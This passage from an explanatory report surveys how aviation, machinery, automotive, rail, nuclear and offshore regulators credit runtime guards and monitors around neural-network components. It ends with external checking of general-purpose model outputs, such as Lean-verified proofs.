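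### The European proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA has begun turning this guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 AI, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The FAA, Boeing and Thales were in the group that helped develop the notice, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

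Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued its second proposal. A company that wants a binding European rule on how much credit to give a guard therefore has to wait.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 AI, including operations with no human user present. Guards are more important in those operations because much of the existing guidance relies on a person to notice and correct the AI's mistakes.

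*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes delegated oversight, an idea that bears on credit. In delegated oversight, an independent system takes over monitoring from a human. If that system has to judge a camera view as a pilot would, it has the same problem as the guards for cars.

The other idea is a "net safety benefit". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains that an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level. An EASA board would judge each case, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system could go below a set minimum. If a warning system prevented four accidents for every one it caused, a conventional assessment would count only the accidents it caused.

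This credit comes from a comparison of total harm, much like Waymo's argument for early deployment, rather than from a guard or evidence that the network seldom fails. If EASA keeps its present ceiling, a one-level reduction could bring some level B functions within it. The applicant would still need good evidence of the accidents the system prevents, which is hard to collect before the system enters service.

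### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA prefers to start with real projects and write general guidance later. Its regulations already require a system to perform its intended function and keep the risk from failures acceptable. The agency expects these requirements to be adequate for neural networks that stay fixed after training. Where existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence will satisfy the rules and record the agreement in an issue paper for that project.

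In its roadmap, the FAA avoids talking about trust in AI because it holds that personifying software blurs responsibility, which should stay with the people who design it. "Trustworthiness route" is therefore an awkward label for the FAA's approach, but much of the evidence the FAA wants is about the network itself.

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model that it wants measured. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as precision, behaviour inside and outside the design domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. For example, a sensitivity test for a network that recommends cruising altitudes might check whether a one-knot change in the forecast wind changes the recommendation by thousands of feet.

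The FAA worries that the industry's draft standard for machine learning focuses too much on development processes and too little on the model that will fly. SMIRK's weakness with construction workers shows this worry is reasonable. EASA also requires performance tests, so the two regulators differ mainly in emphasis.

The FAA and NASA are also exploring a more general kind of assurance case based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need. Correctness means that the system behaves as specified. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, because engineers may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviours. A guard can support innocuity without identifying these behaviours, as long as it recognises their dangerous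 results.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest American example is a function developed by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker, that recommends the best cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, explained that the function offered no new capability and that the company chose it to test the certification process (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

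The network is at level D because it only gives advice and a pilot always decides whether to follow it. Collins sent the FAA descriptions of the network, its design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy, reliability and the requirements of the advisory function. After more than a year of work, Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations. An approved issue paper now records the method, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

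The FAA held the network to the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional program, even though it was only a component within a larger piece of software. The safety argument at the network's assigned level relied on evidence about the network itself, so this is a case of the trustworthiness route that a regulator accepted.

It is also about as easy as a real case can be, because the network imitates an existing algorithm and engineers can calculate a reference answer for as many test inputs as they like. Nobody can do that for photographs of pedestrians. The public details come mainly from people at Collins (one of Bezzecchi's co-authors works there) and don't include error rates. The issue paper establishes an acceptable kind of evidence for a low-risk function, but it isn't a precedent for level A.

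Bad altitude advice is only a minor hazard partly because the pilot can reject it. In effect, the pilot justified the low level as a guard would, before Collins supplied any evidence about the network. Certification has long given credit for what crews can do, but a pilot isn't always a dependable check. In a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human in the loop isn't enough. For some narrow hazards, a simple automatic guard would be easier to test than a pilot's attention.

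### Approval based on runtime assurance

ASTM F3269, an industry standard published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to use runtime assurance to bound aircraft functions that are too complex to assure by conventional methods. An F3269 design depends mainly on assuring the parts around the complex function, whereas the Collins method supplies evidence about the network itself.

A standard from an industry body doesn't bind a regulator. An applicant who wants to use F3269 has to persuade the authority to accept it for the aircraft in question, and the FAA's roadmap shows how cautious such a conversation might be. It treats runtime assurance for AI as a research topic and lists three questions:

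1. Did the designers build the model that evaluates the AI's output correctly?
2. If the backup can guarantee safe behaviour, why isn't it the primary system?
3. How confident can anyone be that the backup really can guarantee it?

The second question has a good general answer. A fallback that makes a drone hover keeps it safe but doesn't deliver the parcel. The first and third questions are harder, and they are the ones an assurance case for a guard has to address anyway. They are much easier to answer for a geofence than for a guard that has to recognise other aircraft through a camera.

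The roadmap also describes the basic idea of runtime assurance as keeping a system's output below a preset threshold. This description covers only the simplest guards and leaves out those that predict whether the fallback can still recover the system.

European drone rules came closer to giving a guard full credit. EASA adopted version 2.0 of SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone operations. For flights next to more sensitive areas, it required that no single failure take the drone past a buffer around its permitted airspace. It also required recognised development standards for software whose errors could lead directly to such an escape. One reading is that if an independent device cuts the motors at the boundary, an error in the navigation network doesn't lead directly to an escape, so the standards apply to the device rather than the network. The rule wasn't specific to machine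 learning and didn't depend on F3269, but it follows the logic of the dependability route in almost exactly the case where that route works best.

Crewed aircraft may combine the two routes. Evans quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, as saying that learned modules must operate within guardrails that detect faults, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning for only three functions: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. All three concern the aircraft's position or surroundings, the hardest kind of output for a conventional guard to check. Durand was describing a design, so the remarks don't show how much credit the FAA will give the guardrails.

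### The shared standard that isn't finished

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic and don't want to certify each network twice. For conventional software, both regulators accept the same standard. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on an equivalent standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

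*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service, and only learned parts at level C or below, which in practice means levels C and D. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

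The draft's limit applies to the level of the learned item, which engineers assign after considering the architecture. This seems to allow a level C network behind a level A guard, although the presentation doesn't work through such a case. According to the presentation, a safety assessment of the whole function still comes first.

The draft and EASA's guidance also differ for air traffic control, which has its own scale of software levels. The draft extends to the second of these levels, which EASA's table places alongside aircraft level C, but EASA's ceiling excludes it. A developer of a tool for air traffic controllers could therefore follow the whole standard and find that EASA wasn't ready to accept the result.

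### Tools that engineers check completely

EASA is most lenient with AI that engineers use to design and test aircraft but that does not run on board. Software tools for this work already need qualification if a mistake in them could go unnoticed because nobody checks their output. In the September conference paper, EASA extends this principle to AI-based tools. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output without such a check, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk.

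This is the dependability route with full credit. A company could have a language model write a test procedure and need no evidence about the model, as long as qualified people verify the whole procedure by other means. The output must be fully verified, which is demanding. If an AI tool labels 10,000 training images and engineers check 500, they still rely on the tool for the other 9,500. The verification must also be independent. A second AI model trained on similar data might miss the same mislabelled pedestrians, as two perception systems can.

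By the same principle, a neural-network verifier would probably need qualification if no other software could check its proofs, because engineers would have to rely on it.

EASA gives more credit for checking a tool than for guarding a network in flight, which is consistent because the guard's task is harder. Engineers on the ground can spend weeks checking a result and discard it if it is bad. A guard has a fraction of a second and imperfect sensors, and the aircraft must be in a safe state after every rejection.

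### What an applicant can ask for now

These positions have different consequences for different learned functions.

| Learned function | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Level D advice that a pilot can reject | Within the accepted range | Collins has an approved method |
| A level C function | Possible with learning assurance, plus a monitor if gaps remain | Case by case, after experience at lower levels |
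| A network behind a level A guard, where failure of both is catastrophic | Level C at best, and only on the permissive reading | Case by case, with the questions about runtime assurance to answer |
| A level A or B network | Not accepted at first | A longer-term aim |

In 2024, the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. Neither regulator has published a general method that would let an airliner use an unassured network behind an assured guard.

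This caution is easier to defend for perception than for simple physical limits. If a guard depends on the same cameras as the network, it is prudent to treat the network as a critical part. If the guard needs only altitude and speed, as in the VISTA tests, requiring level C evidence for the network adds cost without addressing the guard's main weaknesses, which are its sensors, its fallback and the limits its designers forgot to set. Regulators could reasonably reply that they have seen few such guards in civil service, and that flights of a research aircraft don't establish what a passenger aircraft needs.

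The lack of credit for guards matters most when a network is retrained. The FAA expects each new version of a network to go through safety assurance again. Durand would like a way to update models periodically without full recertification, and calls safe updating "the next big question". Wan and colleagues' theorem is one answer, at least for guards that can certify a set of safe actions in advance. Under the FAA's present approach, a company that retrained a network behind such a guard every two months would still have to assure six new versions a year, even if it never changed the guard.

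## How rules for cars, machinery, railways and nuclear plants divide the credit

Aviation regulators want evidence about a neural network even when a guard contains the hazard, but in a factory a guard can make the network almost irrelevant to the safety argument. For example, a network might plan the movements of a robot arm that stacks boxes inside a fenced cell. One side of the cell is open so that workers can bring in pallets, and the arm could hit someone who walks in.

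### One robot, two safety arguments

In the first design, a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams, covers the opening. When anything breaks a beam, a relay cuts the motor power and applies the brakes. Engineers usually assume that people walk in at 1.6 m/s. If the curtain and the brakes together need 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, a person covers 0.8 metres before it stops. The curtain therefore has to stand at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach, plus a margin for a hand that passes between two beams before breaking one.

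The half-second has to hold for the heaviest box at the highest speed, so a conventional limiter must cap the speed the planner can command. With the limiter in place, the safety argument doesn't depend on evidence about the planner, so the factory can retrain the planner every night.

The curtain stops the arm for pallets as well as people, unless the factory adds sensors that let pallets through. In the second design, the factory replaces the curtain with cameras and a second network that stops the arm only for people. That network is the safety function. Such functions on robots are commonly required to have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If people approach ten times an hour, the network must miss fewer than one approach in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million representative approaches without a miss.

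The light curtain may have the same target, but it tests its own beams continually, and engineers can calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts.

### What European law requires of each design

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. The Regulation lists products that an outside body must assess before sale, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Light curtains are on a second list of products, which manufacturers can assess themselves if they fully follow harmonised standards, the European standards that count as a way of meeting the law.

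Someone could argue that "self-evolving" excludes networks whose training ends before sale, as it does for most person-detectors. Such a detector would then fall under the second list, with other devices that detect people. For now it would probably still need an outside assessment because, according to EUROGIP, no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, an AI system built into a product is high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product has to undergo an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance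 optimisation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The person-detector clearly meets the definition. The planner's purpose is to move boxes quickly, so it can qualify only through the effects of its failure. If it swings the arm towards a worker who has just walked in, the curtain stops the arm before anyone is hurt, but without the curtain the same mistake could kill. The definition doesn't mention guards, so a lenient reading takes the curtain into account and a strict one ignores it, much like the two readings of EASA's restriction on assurance levels.

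The answer hardly matters for this robot, because an ordinary industrial robot needs no outside assessment, so the planner fails the second test either way. It matters for products that always need outside assessment, such as vehicle servicing lifts. On the strict reading, a learned controller in such a lift would be high-risk no matter how good the lift's mechanical lock was.

| | Light curtain with learned planner | Learned person-detector |
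|---|---|---|
| What stops the arm | Beams, relay and brakes | Cameras, network and brakes |
| Outside assessment | Not needed if the curtain's maker follows harmonised standards | Needed if "self-evolving" covers the network, and probably needed for now in any case |
| Safety component under the AI Act | The planner only on a strict reading | Yes |
| High-risk AI | Probably not | Yes, if the law requires an outside assessment |
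| Extra requirements for AI | None for high-risk systems | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

The date in the last row comes from the same amendments. The AI Act's full high-risk rules used to apply directly to machinery. The European Union moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered cars, trains and aircraft, where only a few of the Act's articles apply and each industry's own law has to supply the rest. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI in products that stay directly under the Act start on the same date.

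This leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without its AI requirements. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation, object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver then has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

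The gap is real, but it is narrower than the forklift example suggests. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from the first day, and a braking system meant to prevent collisions is clearly a safety component under the new definition. The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. However, these records are kept to answer requests from national authorities, so the forklift driver or a union safety representative may never see them.

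### The general standard for safety functions

Many industries' safety standards derive from IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety functions of all kinds and grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, but the entry applies to AI that corrects faults while a system is running, not to a network that recognises people. A developer can also depart from the advice by giving reasons that the assessor accepts, so the entry is not a ban on AI, though people often cite the standard as one. The larger obstacle for a learned component is that the standard calls for developers to specify the software fully and check each stage against the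 one before.

The standard is more useful on how much credit an ordinary control system can have when a separate safety function protects against its failures. Engineers don't have to develop the control system to any SIL, but they must show that it is independent of the safety function and support its claimed failure rate with evidence. If they claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the control system counts as a safety system and has to meet the standard.

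In a chemical plant, for example, a learned controller might regulate the pressure in a tank while a conventional trip closes the inlet valve if the pressure gets too high. If the controller is credited with the largest permitted claim and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the tank overpressurises at most once in 100 million hours. The limit on claims would also allow the geofenced drone's partial credit of one dangerous command in 1,000 hours, but not its full credit of one in a million hours.

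ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It classifies each application by how the system uses AI and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
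|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make the decision automatically | The person-detector that stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making that decision | A network that diagnoses wear in the brakes |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with or without automated decisions | A tool that helps write the safety software |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The learned pressure controller, which determines how often the trip has to act |
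| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | The planner behind the light curtain |

Levels C and D differ in whether the AI component affects how often the protection is needed. The light curtain acts whenever someone enters the cell, whatever the planner is doing, so the planner belongs in level D. If the factory instead used a guard that stopped the arm only when it came too close to a person, a bad planner would trigger the guard more often. The planner would then belong in level C, and the safety argument would need an estimate of that rate or a pessimistic assumption about it.

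The second classification has three classes. Engineers can assure Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods for showing it has them. For Class III, nobody can identify such properties and methods. TR 5469 considers Class III technology unsuitable unless it is at usage level D.

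A large network that recognises people could be in Class II or Class III, depending on which route an engineer favours. Supporters of the trustworthiness route would put it in Class II, with learning assurance supplying the missing methods. If, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, nobody understands such networks well enough, it would be closer to Class III. Engineers can use TR 5469 to state their position, but not to resolve this disagreement.

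TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is meant to succeed it, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that the guidance keeps the same three uses of AI. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were still at an early stage when comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

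### How car standards split a requirement

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, has four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers find the level by rating how severe the injuries could be (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (up to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). The standard sets the level with a table, which gives the same result as adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

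This gives a human driver credit much as the pilot got credit in the Collins altitude adviser. For a potentially fatal failure in everyday driving, a car that the driver can still easily control scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is level B. The same car with no driver to correct the failure scores 10, which is level D.

Engineers can then split the requirement between two independent parts:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
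|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

The first split in each row follows the dependability route and gives the guard full credit. A learned driving model can have QM status, meaning no integrity level, if a level D checker prevents the dangerous outcome by itself. In aviation, the network behind a level A guard would still need level C. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the use of software without an integrity level in cars as a precedent for their approach.

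The split is allowed only if each part satisfies the original safety requirement on its own, and engineers must look for anything that could make both fail together. If the requirement is "never hit a pedestrian" and the checker uses a neural network to find pedestrians, that network is part of the checker and needs level D. Two learned perception systems at level B would also be a permitted split in principle, but their developers would have to show that the systems are independent, which is the hardest thing to show about two perception systems.

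ISO 26262 also deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers shortfalls that occur while every part works as its designers intended, such as a network missing a pedestrian.

### What the learned part has to show

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, and manage data with the same care as other safety-related work. They then analyse how the AI could fall short of its requirements, test it, and monitor it in use. The results go into an assurance argument for the AI system, which supports the argument for the whole vehicle.

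This closely resembles AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance, and it has the same limitation. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set an error rate that would make a pedestrian detector good enough for level B or level D. It also accepts architectural measures, such as redundancy or a monitor, so a developer can combine it with a split from ISO 26262 as long as they explain in the safety argument how much each one contributes.

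### Testing the safety case on the road

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the assurance case the thing to evaluate. It lists many issues the case should address but doesn't prescribe an architecture or a minimum test distance. Under the standard, the company should also keep checking after deployment whether the case is still true.

The main tool for this is the safety performance indicator. Each indicator links a claim in the safety case to a quantity the company can measure and sets a threshold for it. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in serious doubt. An ordinary performance figure, such as passengers carried per day, is not a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

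Suppose a company's case gives its driving model partial credit by claiming that the model triggers the guard at most once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, completes 7,000 hours a week, so the company expects the model to trigger the guard no more than about seven times. If it does so 15 times, the claim is doubtful, because a true rate of seven a week would produce 15 or more only about once in 175 weeks. The company can then retrain the model, restrict where the cars drive, or give the model less credit and show that the guard is good enough to make up the difference.

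An indicator of this kind responds much faster than a count of deaths and can show within a week that a software update has made a driving model worse. But it supports only the claim it tests. The guard's interventions don't reveal dangers that the guard misses, so the company needs another indicator for those, perhaps based on near misses that human reviewers find in recorded video.

### The UN rules on automated driving

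The first worldwide rules for driverless cars also rely on an assurance case. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The second version, a global technical regulation, is a template, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The United States, China and Canada can each decide whether to put it into national law.

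In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the binding version on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech, manufacturers must show this with an audited safety management system and a documented safety case. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor the cars in service and report serious events. Being safer than the average driver presumably wouldn't be enough, because the average includes drunk and distracted driving.

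The rules don't specify how much credit to give a guard. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, and lists fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of driving functions as possible responses. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply the human benchmark and doesn't treat any single approach as better. A company could submit a case based on a conventional checker or on evidence about a single large network, and the approval authority would have to judge either on its merits.

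This makes the rules flexible but puts a heavy burden on the authorities. Two of them could disagree about how much credit a learned checker deserves, even though they must recognise each other's approvals. The working group expects to draft at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the forum's work, so later versions may cover this in more detail.

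### Driving models with a second system watching

NVIDIA, which makes chips and driving software, runs two complete driving systems side by side in a Mercedes-Benz car, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026. One, Alpamayo, is a large learned model that turns camera images into driving decisions. The other is an older system built from separate modules that engineers can trace more easily. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when there is high confidence that the model can handle the situation, and otherwise switches to the older system.

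The layout resembles Simplex, but it earns credit as a guard only if the evaluator's judgement is reliable. If that judgement depends on how confident the learned model is, the design has the bypass that Wan and colleagues warn about. The older system also needs neural networks to interpret camera images. Huang presented it as a safety guardrail but gave no failure rate for it or for the evaluator. The car went on sale as driver assistance, so a human has to watch the road and receives much of the safety credit.

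Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, gives a more explicit argument for its Primary-Guardian-Fallback design, published in 2024. The primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane goes, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's prediction. An error in only one of the three doesn't produce a wrong result. If the primary is wrong, the guardian can reject its prediction, and if the guardian wrongly rejects a good prediction, the fallback can still be right.

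A wrong result therefore requires at least two of the systems to fail at once. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, the combination fails at most about three times in 100 million, because there are three possible pairs. With a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair, the limit rises to about three in a million. In Mobileye's design, no system serves as an assured guard. The credit depends on the claim that the three seldom fail together, and that claim is as hard to test as it would be for any pair of perception systems.

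### Obstacle detection for trains

Railways divide the credit differently because conventional equipment already prevents the worst collisions. Signalling systems developed to SIL 4 keep trains apart without cameras, but they can't detect a fallen tree or a person on the track. Human drivers watch for these, so a driverless train on an open line needs another way to detect them.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska worked through an argument for such a detector in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023). GoA 4 is the highest grade of train automation and needs no staff on board. They started with the error rates of single detection channels, which can be neural networks or conventional image processing, and combined the channels in pairs. Their final design has three independent two-channel modules and a voter. They calculated how often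 this design would miss an obstacle and concluded that, under plausible assumptions, the rate could be acceptable for low-speed freight trains in certain settings.

This argument depends mainly on the modules missing obstacles independently, and rare hard cases undermine that independence, as they do for two perception systems in a car. Suppose each module misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the train proceeds only if all three report a clear track. If the misses are independent, the train fails to stop for one obstacle in a billion. But if one obstacle in 10,000 is so unusual that each module misses it 90% of the time, all three miss about 73 obstacles in a million, about 73,000 times as many.

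Restricting the argument to low speeds makes it more realistic. A freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 770 metres from 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the detector has to recognise a person at a distance at which human drivers often can't, or with a curve hiding the track. A train can also tolerate a cautious detector better than a car can. If each module raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train stops needlessly about three times in 100 hours, which delays traffic but seldom hurts anyone.

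Like IEC 61508, the older railway software standard EN 50128 advises against using AI to correct faults in high-integrity software. It has no equally specific guidance on using AI to recognise obstacles. A railway that wants to run trains with an AI obstacle detector therefore has to persuade its safety authority with a case like this one, and the authority has no agreed error rate to judge it against.

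### Nuclear plants and offshore platforms

Nuclear regulators have said more about AI. In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators want scrutiny to depend on how serious a failure of the AI would be and how much the AI can do without a human. A neural network that suggests when to replace a pump needs much less evidence than one that could prevent a shutdown.

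Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a 2024 assessment, expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. The Commission is concerned about the opacity of learned models, rare inputs and the lack of a reliable way to know the right answer. It also anticipates autonomous operation in a proposed rule for very small reactors. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds software on this division of roles, so they have an interest in presenting it as a requirement. They acknowledge that neither document is a binding rule on AI.

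The Commission's position makes sense for a reactor because the shutdown system has little need for AI. It measures temperature, pressure and neutron levels and compares each with a limit. A network would add faults that nobody can rule out, and installing several identical copies wouldn't help because they would share the same faults. Grosvenor and colleagues note that such shared software faults are already the main concern about common-cause failures in digital reactor controls.

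Havtil, Norway's offshore oil and gas regulator, reaches a similar position through its existing rules. Those rules require barriers, measures that stop an accident from developing or limit its harm, such as a valve that closes a well when the pressure rises. Where a platform needs more than one barrier, they must be sufficiently independent. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* confirms that these requirements apply to AI. So if one learned model sets the alarm limits for both a gas detector and a shutdown valve, the company can hardly count them as two barriers.

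Since 2015, Norwegian rules have defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. In *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (2025), Lootz, Bergh and Heide argue that this definition becomes more important with AI. A company that knows little about how its network could fail must count that ignorance as part of the risk, even if the network has performed well so far.

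Havtil also criticises companies that rely on people to watch the AI and step in when it fails. People lose track of the situation when they monitor automation for long periods, and they tend to trust it too much. The same concern applies to any safety case that relies on a human operator as the guard, including those for driver-assistance systems. Havtil says that it has received no reports of offshore AI incidents and that the industry has no criteria for reporting them. The lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that the systems are safe.

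### Where stopping is safe

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish unsafe failures from safe ones, such as a broken train coming to a halt. Industries differ in how easily a guard can turn a dangerous situation into a safe failure.

| System | Is stopping safe? | What the guard has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot | Yes, within a second or so | Anything that crosses the beams |
| Forklift among workers | Usually, though hard braking can throw the load | People, as distinct from pallets and shelves |
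| Train | Usually, after hundreds of metres | Other trains by signalling, and obstacles by perception |
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction stops in seconds, but cooling must continue | Temperature, pressure and neutron levels |
| Offshore platform | Wells can be shut, but gas and oil remain on board | Pressure, gas and fire |
| Car | It depends on where the car stops | Other road users |
| Airliner | Not in flight | It depends on the function |

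As with the hovering drone, engineers can make the guard very sensitive because stopping is safe. If the light curtain stops the robot by mistake ten times a day, the factory loses some production but nobody gets hurt. Car makers don't have this freedom, because a car that stops in a live lane reduces one danger but may create another. If a human who should take over doesn't respond, the UN rules require the car to bring itself to what AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* calls a "mitigated risk condition".

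Even a reliable shutdown may be only the first step in making a reactor safe, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and, a day later, more than 10 megawatts. The guard therefore includes pumps and emergency power as well as the control rods. All of this equipment is conventional, so the safety case can still rely on it without taking any credit for AI.

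The forklift, by contrast, can stop safely at almost any moment, but a guard that stopped it for every object would never let it approach a shelf. A factory can avoid this by closing some aisles to people with gates that cut the truck's power when opened. Inside those aisles, the forklift needs no more evidence about its network than the robot planner does. Where people and trucks must share the floor, the safety case needs a person-detector, unless the truck moves slowly enough for a simple bumper to stop it before it hurts anyone.

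## Systems built mostly from a general-purpose model

Cars, reactors and factory robots contain plenty of conventional machinery that engineers can use to build a guard. Engineers have much less to work with when a large language model plans a household robot's work, advises the operator of a chemical plant or writes the plant's control software. They usually buy access to a general-purpose model instead of training one. They then describe the job in a prompt and wrap some software around the model.

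In their October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby rank systems by how much of the work AI does. The ranking runs from a car, whose learned parts are surrounded by ordinary engineering, to a general model that operates a computer and attempts almost any office task. They argue that as the AI's share grows, developers rely more on making the model itself trustworthy. That requires aligning an opaque model, or training it to do reliably what people intend, which they call an intractable problem. They conclude that effort should go into system design and checks outside the model.

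The conclusion is strongest where software can check the model's output without any information about the model.

### Outputs that software can check

Lean is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules. A proof by a careless or dishonest author has to pass the same check as any other.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts's post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* covers the disproof, which passed a check in Lean. The same day, OpenAI proved that a Fourier transform on *n* numbers needs about *n* × √(log *n*) operations in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier's article *The FFT Is Not Optimal,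 OpenAI Claims...* covers that result, which also has a Lean proof.

Mathematicians can accept both results without evidence that the model is honest or usually right. They do have to trust the kernel and read the formal statement of the theorem to check that it expresses the question they meant. Unlike with a statistical check, repeated failed attempts by the model don't raise the risk of accepting a wrong proof, because the kernel applies a fixed rule.

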